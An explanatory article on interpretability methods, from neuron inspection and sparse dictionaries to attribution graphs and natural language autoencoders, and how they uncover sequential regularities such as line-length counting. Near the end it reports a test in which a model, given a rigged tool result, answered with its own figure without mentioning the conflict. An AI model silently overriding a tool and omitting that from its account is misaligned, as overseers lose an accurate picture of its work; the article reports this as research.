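# Unexpected sequential regularities in language models and how interpretability finds them

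## What is a sequential regularity, and where in a language model could it show?

A sequential regularity is a pattern in text that depends on order, position, count or distance and helps to predict what comes next. Language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn many such patterns from their training text without anyone programming them in. Engineers specify how a model learns but have much less control over what it learns, so researchers have often found a regularity only by examining a trained model and checking what its internal parts respond to. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Karpathy and others were already inspecting the neurons of text-predicting networks by hand in 2015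 and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

### Four kinds of regularity

Position is the plainest case. Here is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped so that no line runs past 40 characters:

```
Four score and seven years ago our
fathers brought forth on this continent,
```

The word "our" ends 34 characters into its line, and adding "fathers" would bring the line to 42, so the line breaks after "our". Position measured from the start of the document is also informative, because titles, datelines and greetings come early.

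An ordered series, by contrast, is predictable wherever it appears on the page. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the next word is very likely "Thursday", and a list numbered 1, 2, 3 continues with 4. To predict the next item, the model needs the last item and an order it has learned from other texts.

Counting helps predict what comes next in a sentence such as "She packed three things: a torch, a map and". The writer has announced three things and named two, so one more noun should follow and then, probably, a full stop. Researchers often study counting in simpler tasks. *Counting in Small Transformers* uses the histogram task, in which a small model has to count how often each item occurs in a sequence. In A B A C A, for example, A occurs three times and the other letters once each.

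The remaining kind is the distance to an expected end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of examples with lines of at most 50 characters. In the first, the last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The answer is "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so a newline has to come first. If the 13 is changed to 50, the answer becomes "tin", which ends at character 46 and fits. Distance is easy to confuse with position, but it also depends on the limit. A line of 34 characters is nearly full if the limit is 40 and has most of its room left if the limit is 150. The text never states the limit, which is only implied by where the earlier lines broke.

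A person can do all this by glancing at the page, but a language model receives only a list of integers, one for each token. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, often a word or a piece of one. Tokens differ in length, so ten of them might cover thirty characters or sixty. If a model's predictions depend on the number of characters in a line, the model must have computed that number, or something close to it, from the integers.

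### Why prediction rewards such patterns

Training gives it a reason to. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The training procedure then compares this forecast with the token that really came next and computes a loss:

loss = −log₂ p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is in bits. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave the correct token probability 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and two bits if it gave 1/4. After each batch of text, the procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

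Suppose a model that cannot track line length gives a newline probability 0.02 at a place where a newline does come next. Its loss on that token is about 5.6 bits. If tracking the line raises the probability to 0.8, the loss drops to about 0.3 bits, a reduction of log₂(0.8/0.02) = log₂ 40, or roughly 5.3 bits. Tracking also helps slightly in the middle of the line, where the model can rule out a newline and redistribute that 2 percent among the other tokens. This lowers the loss on each ordinary word by about 0.03 bits. Over a line of ten tokens, almost all the benefit comes from the newline, which contributes 5.3 bits, compared with a quarter of a bit for the nine words combined.

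If one token in 10,000 is a newline of this sort, learning the pattern lowers the average loss over the whole training corpus by only about 0.0005 bits per token. Models learn it anyway. Gurnee and colleagues say that even very small models can break lines correctly given enough context. They cite earlier work by Michaud and others, who grouped the predictions of a 70-million-parameter model by the weight changes that would improve each one. Newlines in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 groups.

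The loss doesn't show how a model achieves this 5.3-bit reduction. A newline is also more likely after a full stop than after "the", so a model could get part of the reduction from punctuation alone, without counting anything. To find out whether it counts, one has to examine its internal components.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. The description below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), but leaves out a rescaling step that does not affect the explanation.

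Each token's integer first selects a vector, a list of numbers that runs from a few hundred entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts, attention and then an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron, explained below). Both read the stream and add something to it:

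stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output

Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the original token vector plus the contributions of all the components. This makes the model easier to study, because we can ask what one component contributed and what would happen without it. A matrix then turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

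It helps to imagine a transformer with no layers at all. Elhage and colleagues work through this case: the model converts a token to a vector and the vector straight into a prediction. Such a model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and it can learn nothing that depends on any earlier token. Series, counts and line lengths are all out of its reach. (Many transformers do attach a signal for each token's place in the whole text. That signal numbers the tokens from the beginning, though, and says nothing direct about characters since the last newline.)

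Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer contains several heads working in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to. It computes a "query" vector from the current token's stream and a "key" vector from every available token's stream, then gives the most weight to tokens whose keys match the query, with the weights adding up to one. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what the head copies from those tokens and how it writes this into the current stream.

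In the sequence A B C A B, the natural continuation is C. A head in an early layer copies information about the previous token into each token's stream, so the stream at C records that B came before it. At the second B, the query of a head in a later layer matches that record. The later head's QK half therefore puts the attention weight on C, and its OV half copies C forward, which raises the probability of C as the next token. The later head is called an induction head, and the two heads together form a small circuit, a set of components that jointly carry out one computation. Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in models with two attention layers and no MLPs.

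The split between QK and OV has observable side effects. In a one-layer model, a head that attends to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because QK determines where the head attends and OV separately determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

The MLP works on each token's stream separately and moves nothing between tokens. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. For a stream vector x, a neuron with input weights w_in, bias b and output weights w_out computes

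a = σ(w_in · x + b)

and adds a · w_out to the stream. The single number a is the neuron's activation, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In the OPT models that Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined, σ turns every negative value into zero, so a neuron is either on, and adds its own fixed vector at some strength, or off, and adds nothing. One can run text through the model, note a at every token and look for a pattern. If some neuron's activation climbed steadily along each line and dropped back after each newline, whatever the words were, it would be a good candidate for a line-position neuron.

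Recurrent networks, the older design that Karpathy and others studied, read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size hidden state from each step to the next. They have no attention heads to fetch an earlier token, so the hidden state must hold any information about order or count that a later prediction will need.

### Neurons and features

Reading neurons one at a time is not enough, because a neuron often stands for more than one thing. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context.

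The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if the properties outnumber the neurons, they cannot each have their own. They can share neurons without too much interference only if most of them are absent most of the time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two unrelated properties, say "this is French" and "this is a chess record", each hold for a fraction p of tokens. A single number stores both, with +1 for French, −1 for chess and 0 for neither. A positive value is read as French and a negative one as chess. This fails only when both properties hold and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². The readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each property's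 variance, or about 99 percent when p is 0.01. A linear readout, which can scale and shift the number but can't treat positive and negative values differently, recovers only half, however rare the properties are.

In the same formula, the recovered share is zero when p is one half. This matters for sequential regularities because every token has a position in its line, so position is always present. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes rare properties as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar remark about the character count, which is active nearly all the time. This gives some reason to expect position to share neurons less than most properties do, though it doesn't show that position must have neurons of its own.

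Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. A polysemantic neuron does not prove it, as Shi and colleagues show with an example of two properties stored along perpendicular directions, so that they do not interfere. If those directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both properties, even though there are no more properties than neurons.

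On either account, researchers need to look for features as well as neurons. A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that represents one property of the text, and it may be spread over many neurons. Some features are single directions, but a quantity such as a count may trace a curve, called a feature manifold, through the space of activations. Researchers usually find features with a sparse dictionary, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features.

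Individual neurons are still worth studying, though. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points, over 100 million tokens of text, and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that fired on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and some responded to position. So a sequential regularity could show in a single neuron, in the pattern of tokens that a head attends to, or in a feature that can't be found by looking at any single neuron.

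### Probes, ablation and patching

Observing that an activation rises and falls with some quantity is a first step. Researchers have three standard ways to investigate further, and the work on wrapped text includes an example of each.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku after an early layer, and it accounted for 98.5 percent of the variance in the number of characters since the last newline. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the rest of the model uses it.

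Ablation means removing a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, to see what the model then does worse. When the same researchers removed the part of the stream that carries the character count, the loss rose substantially only at tokens followed by a newline. According to the arithmetic above, nearly all the benefit of tracking the line comes at those tokens.

Patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, or with an average over many runs, to test what the activations cause. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers kept the text the same but replaced the activations typical of 42 characters with those typical of other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

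## How does inspection reveal a regularity that nobody was looking for?

Probing, ablation and patching all begin with a guess. Someone who trains a probe to read the number of characters since the last newline already suspects that the model tracks that number. To find a regularity that nobody suspects, researchers need to start from the model. They use its activations or weights to select a set of text passages, and then look for what the passages have in common.

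### Reading the texts that make a neuron fire

The oldest such method, used in the hand inspection of 2015, is to record one neuron's activation at every token of a large text sample, sort the tokens by activation, and read the passages around the highest ones. It doesn't start from a list of candidate properties, so it can reveal anything a reader can recognise. A statistical screen is faster but narrower. Voita and colleagues, for example, had already decided to look for position when they ranked neurons by how much information their activations carry about it.

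Sequential patterns can be easy to miss, though. The top tokens of a line-position neuron, for instance, might be "of", "committee", "would" and "ing", which have no meaning or grammar in common. They all appear near the right-hand margin, but if the display hides the line breaks, a reader can't see this and the neuron would look like noise. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the neurons and features of language models, has a switch that shows or hides line breaks.

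The highest activations can also give a one-sided picture of a polysemantic neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If its 20 highest activations were all on Korean text, a reader would think it responded only to Korean. If a neuron never fires on the sample, the reader has no activations to inspect. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) presents a method for finding neurons that respond to broad properties of the surrounding text, even some that never fired on the calibration text.

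Inspecting neurons by hand also takes a lot of labour. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. One person spending two minutes on each would need about 10,000 hours, or five working years, to look at them all once.

### Grouping predictions by the weights they depend on

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from predictions instead of neurons. They reasoned that two predictions probably rely on the same machinery if the same change to the weights would improve both. The gradient for a single prediction has one number per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew. If a model uses a particular set of weights to continue numbered lists, the gradient should be concentrated in those weights both for the next track number on an album and for the next chapter number in a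 book, even though the topics and tokens differ.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the model over a body of text and keep the tokens that it predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. A loss of 0.1 nats is 0.14 bits, so the model must have given the correct token a probability above 90 percent.)
2. Discard any token that completes a three-token sequence from earlier in the same passage, because simple copying would predict it. Take 10,000 of the tokens that remain.
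3. For each token i, compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss, using only the weights in the attention and MLP layers.
4. Divide each gradient by its length to get ĝᵢ, so that only its direction counts.
5. For every pair of tokens, compute the similarity 1 − arccos(ĝᵢ · ĝⱼ)/π. This is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite.
6. Pass the 10,000 × 10,000 table of similarities to a spectral clustering algorithm, which sorts the tokens into a chosen number of groups with high similarity inside each group.

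A person then reads the groups. Michaud and colleagues applied the method to the smallest of the Pythia models, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI. The model has 70 million weights, 19 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The researchers chose to use 400 groups, and also tried other values because the theory doesn't specify how many there should be.

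Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a shared reason. One group, which Michaud and colleagues labelled "incrementing numerical sequences", contained predictions of different tokens. Its examples included a track listing that had reached 07, a court opinion numbering its points up to (4), a dental scoring scale running from 0 to 6, and a list of message codes in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation in which 0f follows 0e. Another was a table of contents that numbered items and chapters separately, so that item 12 was chapter 8 and the model had to continue the right series. The algorithm formed this group without being given any information about numbers or lists.

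The examples in the group of fixed-width newlines mentioned earlier include instructions for a graphing calculator and the licence notice at the top of a program. Several lines break in the middle of a sentence, so punctuation can't explain those breaks. The model might have memorized some of them, because the licence notice is standard wording that appears in many source files with the same line breaks. The group is a good reason to suspect that the model tracks line length, but it doesn't prove it. Michaud and colleagues say that the clusters provide examples of skills to study but don't explain the mechanism.

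The selection rules also limit what the method can find. It can miss a regularity that a model has learned only moderately well. The newline in the earlier example would have failed the 90 percent threshold, because a line-tracking model gave it a probability of 0.8. The method also excludes copying, partly because such cases were hard to group in early experiments. And it assumes that each prediction depends on one skill, which the researchers call likely unrealistic.

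The researchers checked the method on an artificial problem with 500 known subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike, on average, than gradients from different ones. They also ran the method, with a looser threshold of one bit, on a model trained only on simple children's stories. It produced groups for the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day" and for the quotation mark that begins a speech. But comparing 10,000 gradients took a few hours on a powerful processor even for the smallest Pythia model, and the researchers describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

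### Training a sparse dictionary

A sparse dictionary deals with polysemantic neurons by replacing the neuron as the thing to read. Bricken and colleagues trained several on a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. At each token, the activations of those neurons form a vector x of 512 numbers. The dictionary first turns x into a list of feature activations,

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

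where ReLU sets negative values to zero and Wₑ, b and bₑ are numbers that training adjusts. It then tries to rebuild the original vector as a sum of directions dᵢ, each of length one, with the feature activations as amounts:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training minimises an error term plus a penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The error term alone wouldn't produce anything readable, since there are many ways to rebuild a vector. The penalty favours descriptions that use little total activation. For example, if two neurons often fire together with activations 3 and 4, and b is zero, a dictionary with one feature per neuron would have a penalty of (3 + 4)λ = 7λ. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) with activation 5 would rebuild the vector just as exactly, with a penalty of 5λ. So if a property of the text drives both neurons together, training will tend to give that property its own feature.

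The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and each was trained on 8 billion activation vectors. To interpret a feature, a researcher looks at the passages on which it is most active, as with a neuron, and then at the tokens whose scores it raises. Finding those tokens is easy in a one-layer model, because nothing comes after the MLP except the conversion to scores. The passages and tokens should be consistent with each other. For example, a feature that is active in a certain kind of text should make more of that text likely.

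Base64 is an encoding that writes arbitrary data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64 strings, and the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. Both made much the same tokens likely, but the digit feature raised the probability of further digits much less than the letter feature did.

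In a base64 string, the token that follows a token made of digits has to start with something other than a digit. Bricken and colleagues trace this pattern to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so "89" becomes one token and never "8" followed by "9". Ten of the 64 characters are digits, so a model that ignored the pattern would put about 16 percent of its probability on tokens that can't come next, which would raise its loss on that prediction by roughly a quarter of a bit. A person reading the string wouldn't see the pattern, because it exists only in the tokens. In the characters of a random base64 string, a digit is as likely after a digit as anywhere else.

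The third feature had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64. (Base64 turns every three characters into four, and three spaces always become "ICAg".) This clue led to the finding that the feature fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues remark that a researcher working from a list of things to check would hardly have thought to look for it.

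Features can also reveal facts about the training data. One feature fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes such as "@pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop that follows. It was active on 0.02 percent of tokens, so the researchers concluded that such abbreviations make up at least one in 10,000 tokens of the training text.

The features could be artifacts of the dictionary rather than properties of the model. To provide some evidence against this, the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and trained a separate dictionary on it. They matched each feature in one dictionary with the most similar feature in the other, and the median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This shows that the features recur when the procedure is repeated with the same data and model design,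 but not that there is one correct set of them. A larger dictionary splits one base64 feature into three, so the number of features depends at least partly on the dictionary size the researcher picks.

### Chains of features that behave like a state machine

Bricken and colleagues also noticed groups of features that behave like a finite-state automaton, a machine with a few states and fixed rules for moving between them. One feature raises the probability of certain tokens. If one of those tokens comes next, it activates another feature, which raises the probability of other tokens, and so on.

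The base64 features are a small example. A digit activates the digit feature, which makes letters likely to come next. A letter activates the letter feature, which makes more base64 tokens likely, whether letters or digits. Together, the features can be read as a two-state machine that will keep producing base64 for as long as the model keeps writing.

The token that the model has just written or read links these features. They don't feed into each other inside the network, so they aren't a circuit in the usual sense. The model learned each one because it helps predict the next token, and they form a chain because the text they came from has that order. The researchers point out that training did not teach the features to work together.

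Long, orderly output is therefore weak evidence that a model is counting. A chain like this could continue for ten tokens or a thousand without recording how many steps have passed. If the model reliably stops after a set number of characters, some other mechanism must track the length.

### Attribution graphs

A large model's dictionary may hold millions of features, with about a hundred active at each token. Researchers can select the ones that matter with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt.

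In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They started with a kind of sparse dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, rather than rebuilding a set of activations as the dictionary above does, so it can replace the MLP. When they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model this way, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a set of test prompts, which were chosen to leave out the easiest predictions.

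For a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, as a separate error term. They also freeze the attention patterns at the values they had when the original model read the prompt, along with the rescaling steps. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum over earlier features:

input to feature t = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t. Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. For example, an earlier feature with activation 2 and connection strength 1.5 contributes 3, and another with activation 1 and strength −0.5 contributes −0.5, so feature t receives 2.5 from the two. Error terms and the vectors of the prompt's tokens get arrows in the same way.

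The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of connections. A pruning algorithm therefore keeps the features and connections that most influence the output, directly or through other features. It typically removes nine in ten features, and the smaller graph still explains about 80 percent of the behaviour that the full graph explains. A person then labels the remaining features, usually hundreds of them, and groups similar ones.

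With this method, the researcher picks the prompt but not the features. In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained features that promote a particular letter in a particular position, such as an A as the second of the remaining letters, and these received input from the matching word in the name. Other features promoted "DA" at the start and then the whole of "DAG". The model kept the letters in order using features tied to positions, and nobody could have learned this from the answer alone.

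To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the activations in one group of features at a time. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the group that promotes "DA", consistent with the graph's arrows. Across their prompts, such experiments generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

Because attention is frozen, however, the graph records what information moved from an earlier token to a later one but not why the model attended to the earlier token. The word "National" had little influence on "DAG" in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its influence runs through the attention patterns. For an ordered series, which earlier item a head attends to may be most of the mechanism. Later versions of the method also decompose attention.

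Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws these graphs for popular models with public weights, so researchers no longer need access to a company's own models. Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* uses the library to replace some of the hand labelling. It selects the most influential features in a graph, measures their activations on a set of related prompts, and sorts the features into roles by how their activations change from prompt to prompt.

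### Asking a language model for the explanation

The other way to reduce the labour of reading is to automate it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to do this for every neuron in the largest GPT-2. GPT-4 first received passages with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short explanation. Then, using only the explanation, it simulated the neuron's activations on further text. Each explanation's score measured how well the simulated activations matched the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match.

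Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, about one for every 300 neurons. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, said that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. Human explanations were still better than GPT-4's. These results date from May 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, but some of the difficulties don't depend on how capable the explainer is.

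A passage-by-passage summary suits properties of tokens better than properties of order. Bills found what the team named the "pattern break" neuron by other means, along with other context-sensitive neurons, meaning neurons whose response to a token depends on what came before it. The name suggests that the neuron responds to items that depart from an established pattern, such as "hammer" in "apple, pear, plum, hammer". If so, its top tokens would look like a random collection of words that are unremarkable in other contexts, and an explainer would have to compare each word with the items before it to see the rule.

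The scoring step makes this worse for any regularity that involves counting. Suppose a neuron fires about 60 characters into each line and the explanation describes this correctly. The scoring model has to count characters to simulate the neuron. If it counts badly, the correct explanation gets a low score.

OpenAI illustrated a further problem with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. In either case, it could have the same activation at every full stop in a five-sentence text. The difference lies in how later components use the signal. One component might raise the scores of capitalised words, while an attention head might use the activations to estimate how many sentences have gone by. No explanation based only on the text and the activations can distinguish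 these two roles, so one would have to ablate the neuron to find out.

Explanations with high scores can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

### Three labels for one neuron

Neuron 237 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model, shows how a label can leave out the order in a text. Its user-written labels on Neuronpedia are "Repeating prefixes of list items" and "special symbols, especially start of section". The automatic explanation, from GPT-4 Turbo, is "numerical values and punctuation marks associated with them".

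All three labels could come from looking at the same numbered lists, where an item's prefix is usually a number and a punctuation mark. Telling the labels apart requires texts for which they imply different responses. The table gives the response each label implies.

| Token in the text | Repeated list prefix | Number and its punctuation | Special symbol or section start |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3." at the start of the third list item | fires | fires | unclear |
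| "Step" at the start of the third instruction | fires | silent | silent |
| "4.50," in the middle of a sentence | silent | fires | silent |
| "§" where it first appears | silent | silent | fires |

The first item of a list also helps distinguish the two labels. A prefix can't repeat on its first appearance, so under the user's label the neuron should not respond at "1." but should respond from "2." onwards. This assumes that "2." counts as a repetition of "1.", which the label doesn't specify. Under the automatic label, the neuron should respond equally to every prefix.

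Neuronpedia lists no score for any of the three labels, so we can't tell from the page which is right, but the contrast between the automatic label and the user's is typical. The automatic label came from a method that pairs tokens with their activations, and it describes the tokens. The user's label describes a relation between one line and the lines before it, and that relation would make the neuron a case of sequential regularity. The automatic label might do well on ordinary text without mentioning this relation, because most list prefixes consist of numbers and punctuation.

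### Describing a whole activation in words

Since 2023, some researchers have moved from labelling neurons one by one to describing everything a model's activations hold at one token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers have learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs but still have to interpret their output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the residual stream at a single token and writes a description of up to 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and reconstructs the original vector from it. Both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. The objective resembles that of a sparse dictionary, with prose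 in place of the list of active features.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average vector and 1 if it is perfect. Initial training on written summaries gave 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training then raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for example, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. These numbers aren't comparable with the GPT-4 scores of 2023, which measured how well an explanation predicts one neuron over many tokens. They therefore aren't evidence that models can now explain the neurons that GPT-4 could not.

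The method has clearly succeeded, though, at finding something unexpected. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was really Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian and, in one case, before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers then suspected the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with replies still in the original language. They say it is hard to imagine what question they could have asked a trained classifier to learn this.

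Descriptions of sequential regularities call for particular caution because Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the summaries in the initial round, was given examples of such regularities to mention. One example was "list promised three items but only two given, third item now required", and another was an open parenthesis that still needs closing. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions are leading and introduce unknown biases. If a description includes a third item that is due, the activation may well contain that information, but the verbalizer had also learned from summaries written under these instructions.

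The descriptions also make false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. This makes a character count hard to trust, because it is a detail and changes at every token. The descriptions also fail to capture 20 to 40 percent of the variance, which could include an exact character count.

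The method also takes a lot of compute. Training on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. The descriptions cannot explain how a model computes something or how it arranges a quantity in its activations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them to generate hypotheses and test those with other methods. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to run a calculation with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's 92.

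## Which single neurons keep track of position?

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) found such neurons by hand in recurrent networks that read text one character at a time. They trained the networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters of mostly plain English) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million characters). The networks were tiny by current standards, with one to three layers of at most 512 units. To inspect a unit, they printed a passage with each character coloured by the unit's value.

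One unit tracked line length. Its value was high at the start of a line and fell slowly with each character until the next newline. Other units switched on inside quotation marks, inside the brackets after "if" in program code, or inside comments. Another grew stronger as code became more deeply indented.

### How a memory cell can count

The readable units came from a type of recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory). Each unit has a memory cell, c, which the network updates at every character:

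cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

Here g is a proposed change between −1 and 1. The forget gate f and the input gate i, both between 0 and 1, control how much of the old value stays and how much of the change is added. The network computes g, f and i from the current character and its own previous output, o · tanh(c), where o is a third gate. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) explains how the gates can turn a cell into a counter. The table gives the paper's gate settings, plus one for storing a new value.

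| Operation | f | i | Effect on the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 1 | adds g, which may be positive or negative |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | keeps the old value |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | becomes zero |
| Store | 0 | 1 | becomes g |

A quote cell needs only three of these operations. It stores 1 at the opening mark, holds it through the quotation and resets at the closing mark. If both marks are the same character, the character alone doesn't determine whether to store or reset. The gates can distinguish the two cases because they also receive the network's previous output, which can indicate whether a quotation is already open.

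A line-length cell could store a value near 1 at each newline, then lower it in one of two ways. With the forget gate f at 1, the cell could subtract 0.01 per character, which would leave 0.30 after 70 characters. With the input gate i at 0 and f at 0.98, it would lose 2 percent of its value per character and reach 0.24. Subtraction works better in one respect, because its steps are all the same size, while the percentage steps are smallest at the end of the line, where the count matters most. Karpathy and colleagues don't say which method their cell used.

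Weiss and colleagues tested whether training leads to real counting by training small networks to accept a run of a's followed by exactly as many b's, with up to 100 of each. In the LSTM, a cell kept the count by moving one way for each a and back for each b, and the network continued to work up to 256 of each. It failed beyond that because its gates never quite reached 0 or 1. If a cell adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, it will be at 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) describes a similar LSTM whose cell state moved by a constant step of about 0.4 for each A. That count ran downwards, like the one in the line-length cell, but the direction makes no difference because later weights can reverse the sign.

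A simpler recurrent design, the GRU (gated recurrent unit), did worse on this task. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a proposal between −1 and 1, so every unit stays in that range, and even a long count must fit within it. The GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained already accepted one b too many for runs longer than 38. On ordinary text, though, Karpathy and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two designs. Lines in *War and Peace* are about 70 characters long, and a GRU can learn to count up to a limit it has met in training.

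### How strong the evidence from 2015 is

Karpathy and colleagues also report that one quote cell stayed on for about 230 characters. This is surprising because training passed gradients back through only 100 characters, so a wrong prediction at the closing quotation mark could not adjust how the network handled an opening mark 230 characters earlier. The researchers suggest that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones. The update rule makes this plausible, since a cell can use the same gate settings to hold its value for 80 characters or 230. Those settings have to be precise, because if nothing is added to the cell, it keeps half its value over 230 characters only if its forget gate f averages about 0.997.

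To check whether the networks really used distant text, the researchers compared them with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from how often it followed the previous 20 in the training text. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network, a GRU, had an average loss of 1.077 per character, compared with 1.195 for the 20-gram model. The best LSTM, the type of network with the readable cells, reached 1.082. The 20-gram model also took up 3 gigabytes, compared with 11 megabytes for the largest network.

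Counting characters can explain only a small part of this gap. Newlines occur about once in 70 characters, so even if the LSTM's loss were lower by 2 at every newline, this would account for about 0.03 of the 0.11 difference. The characters on which the LSTM did better are more informative than the size of the gap. It had a distinct advantage on newlines, and the start of the line is usually outside a 20-character context. Closing braces in the Linux code also show the benefit of longer context. The LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model when the opening brace was within 20 characters, but its advantage grew for distances of up to 60 characters and then slowly faded.

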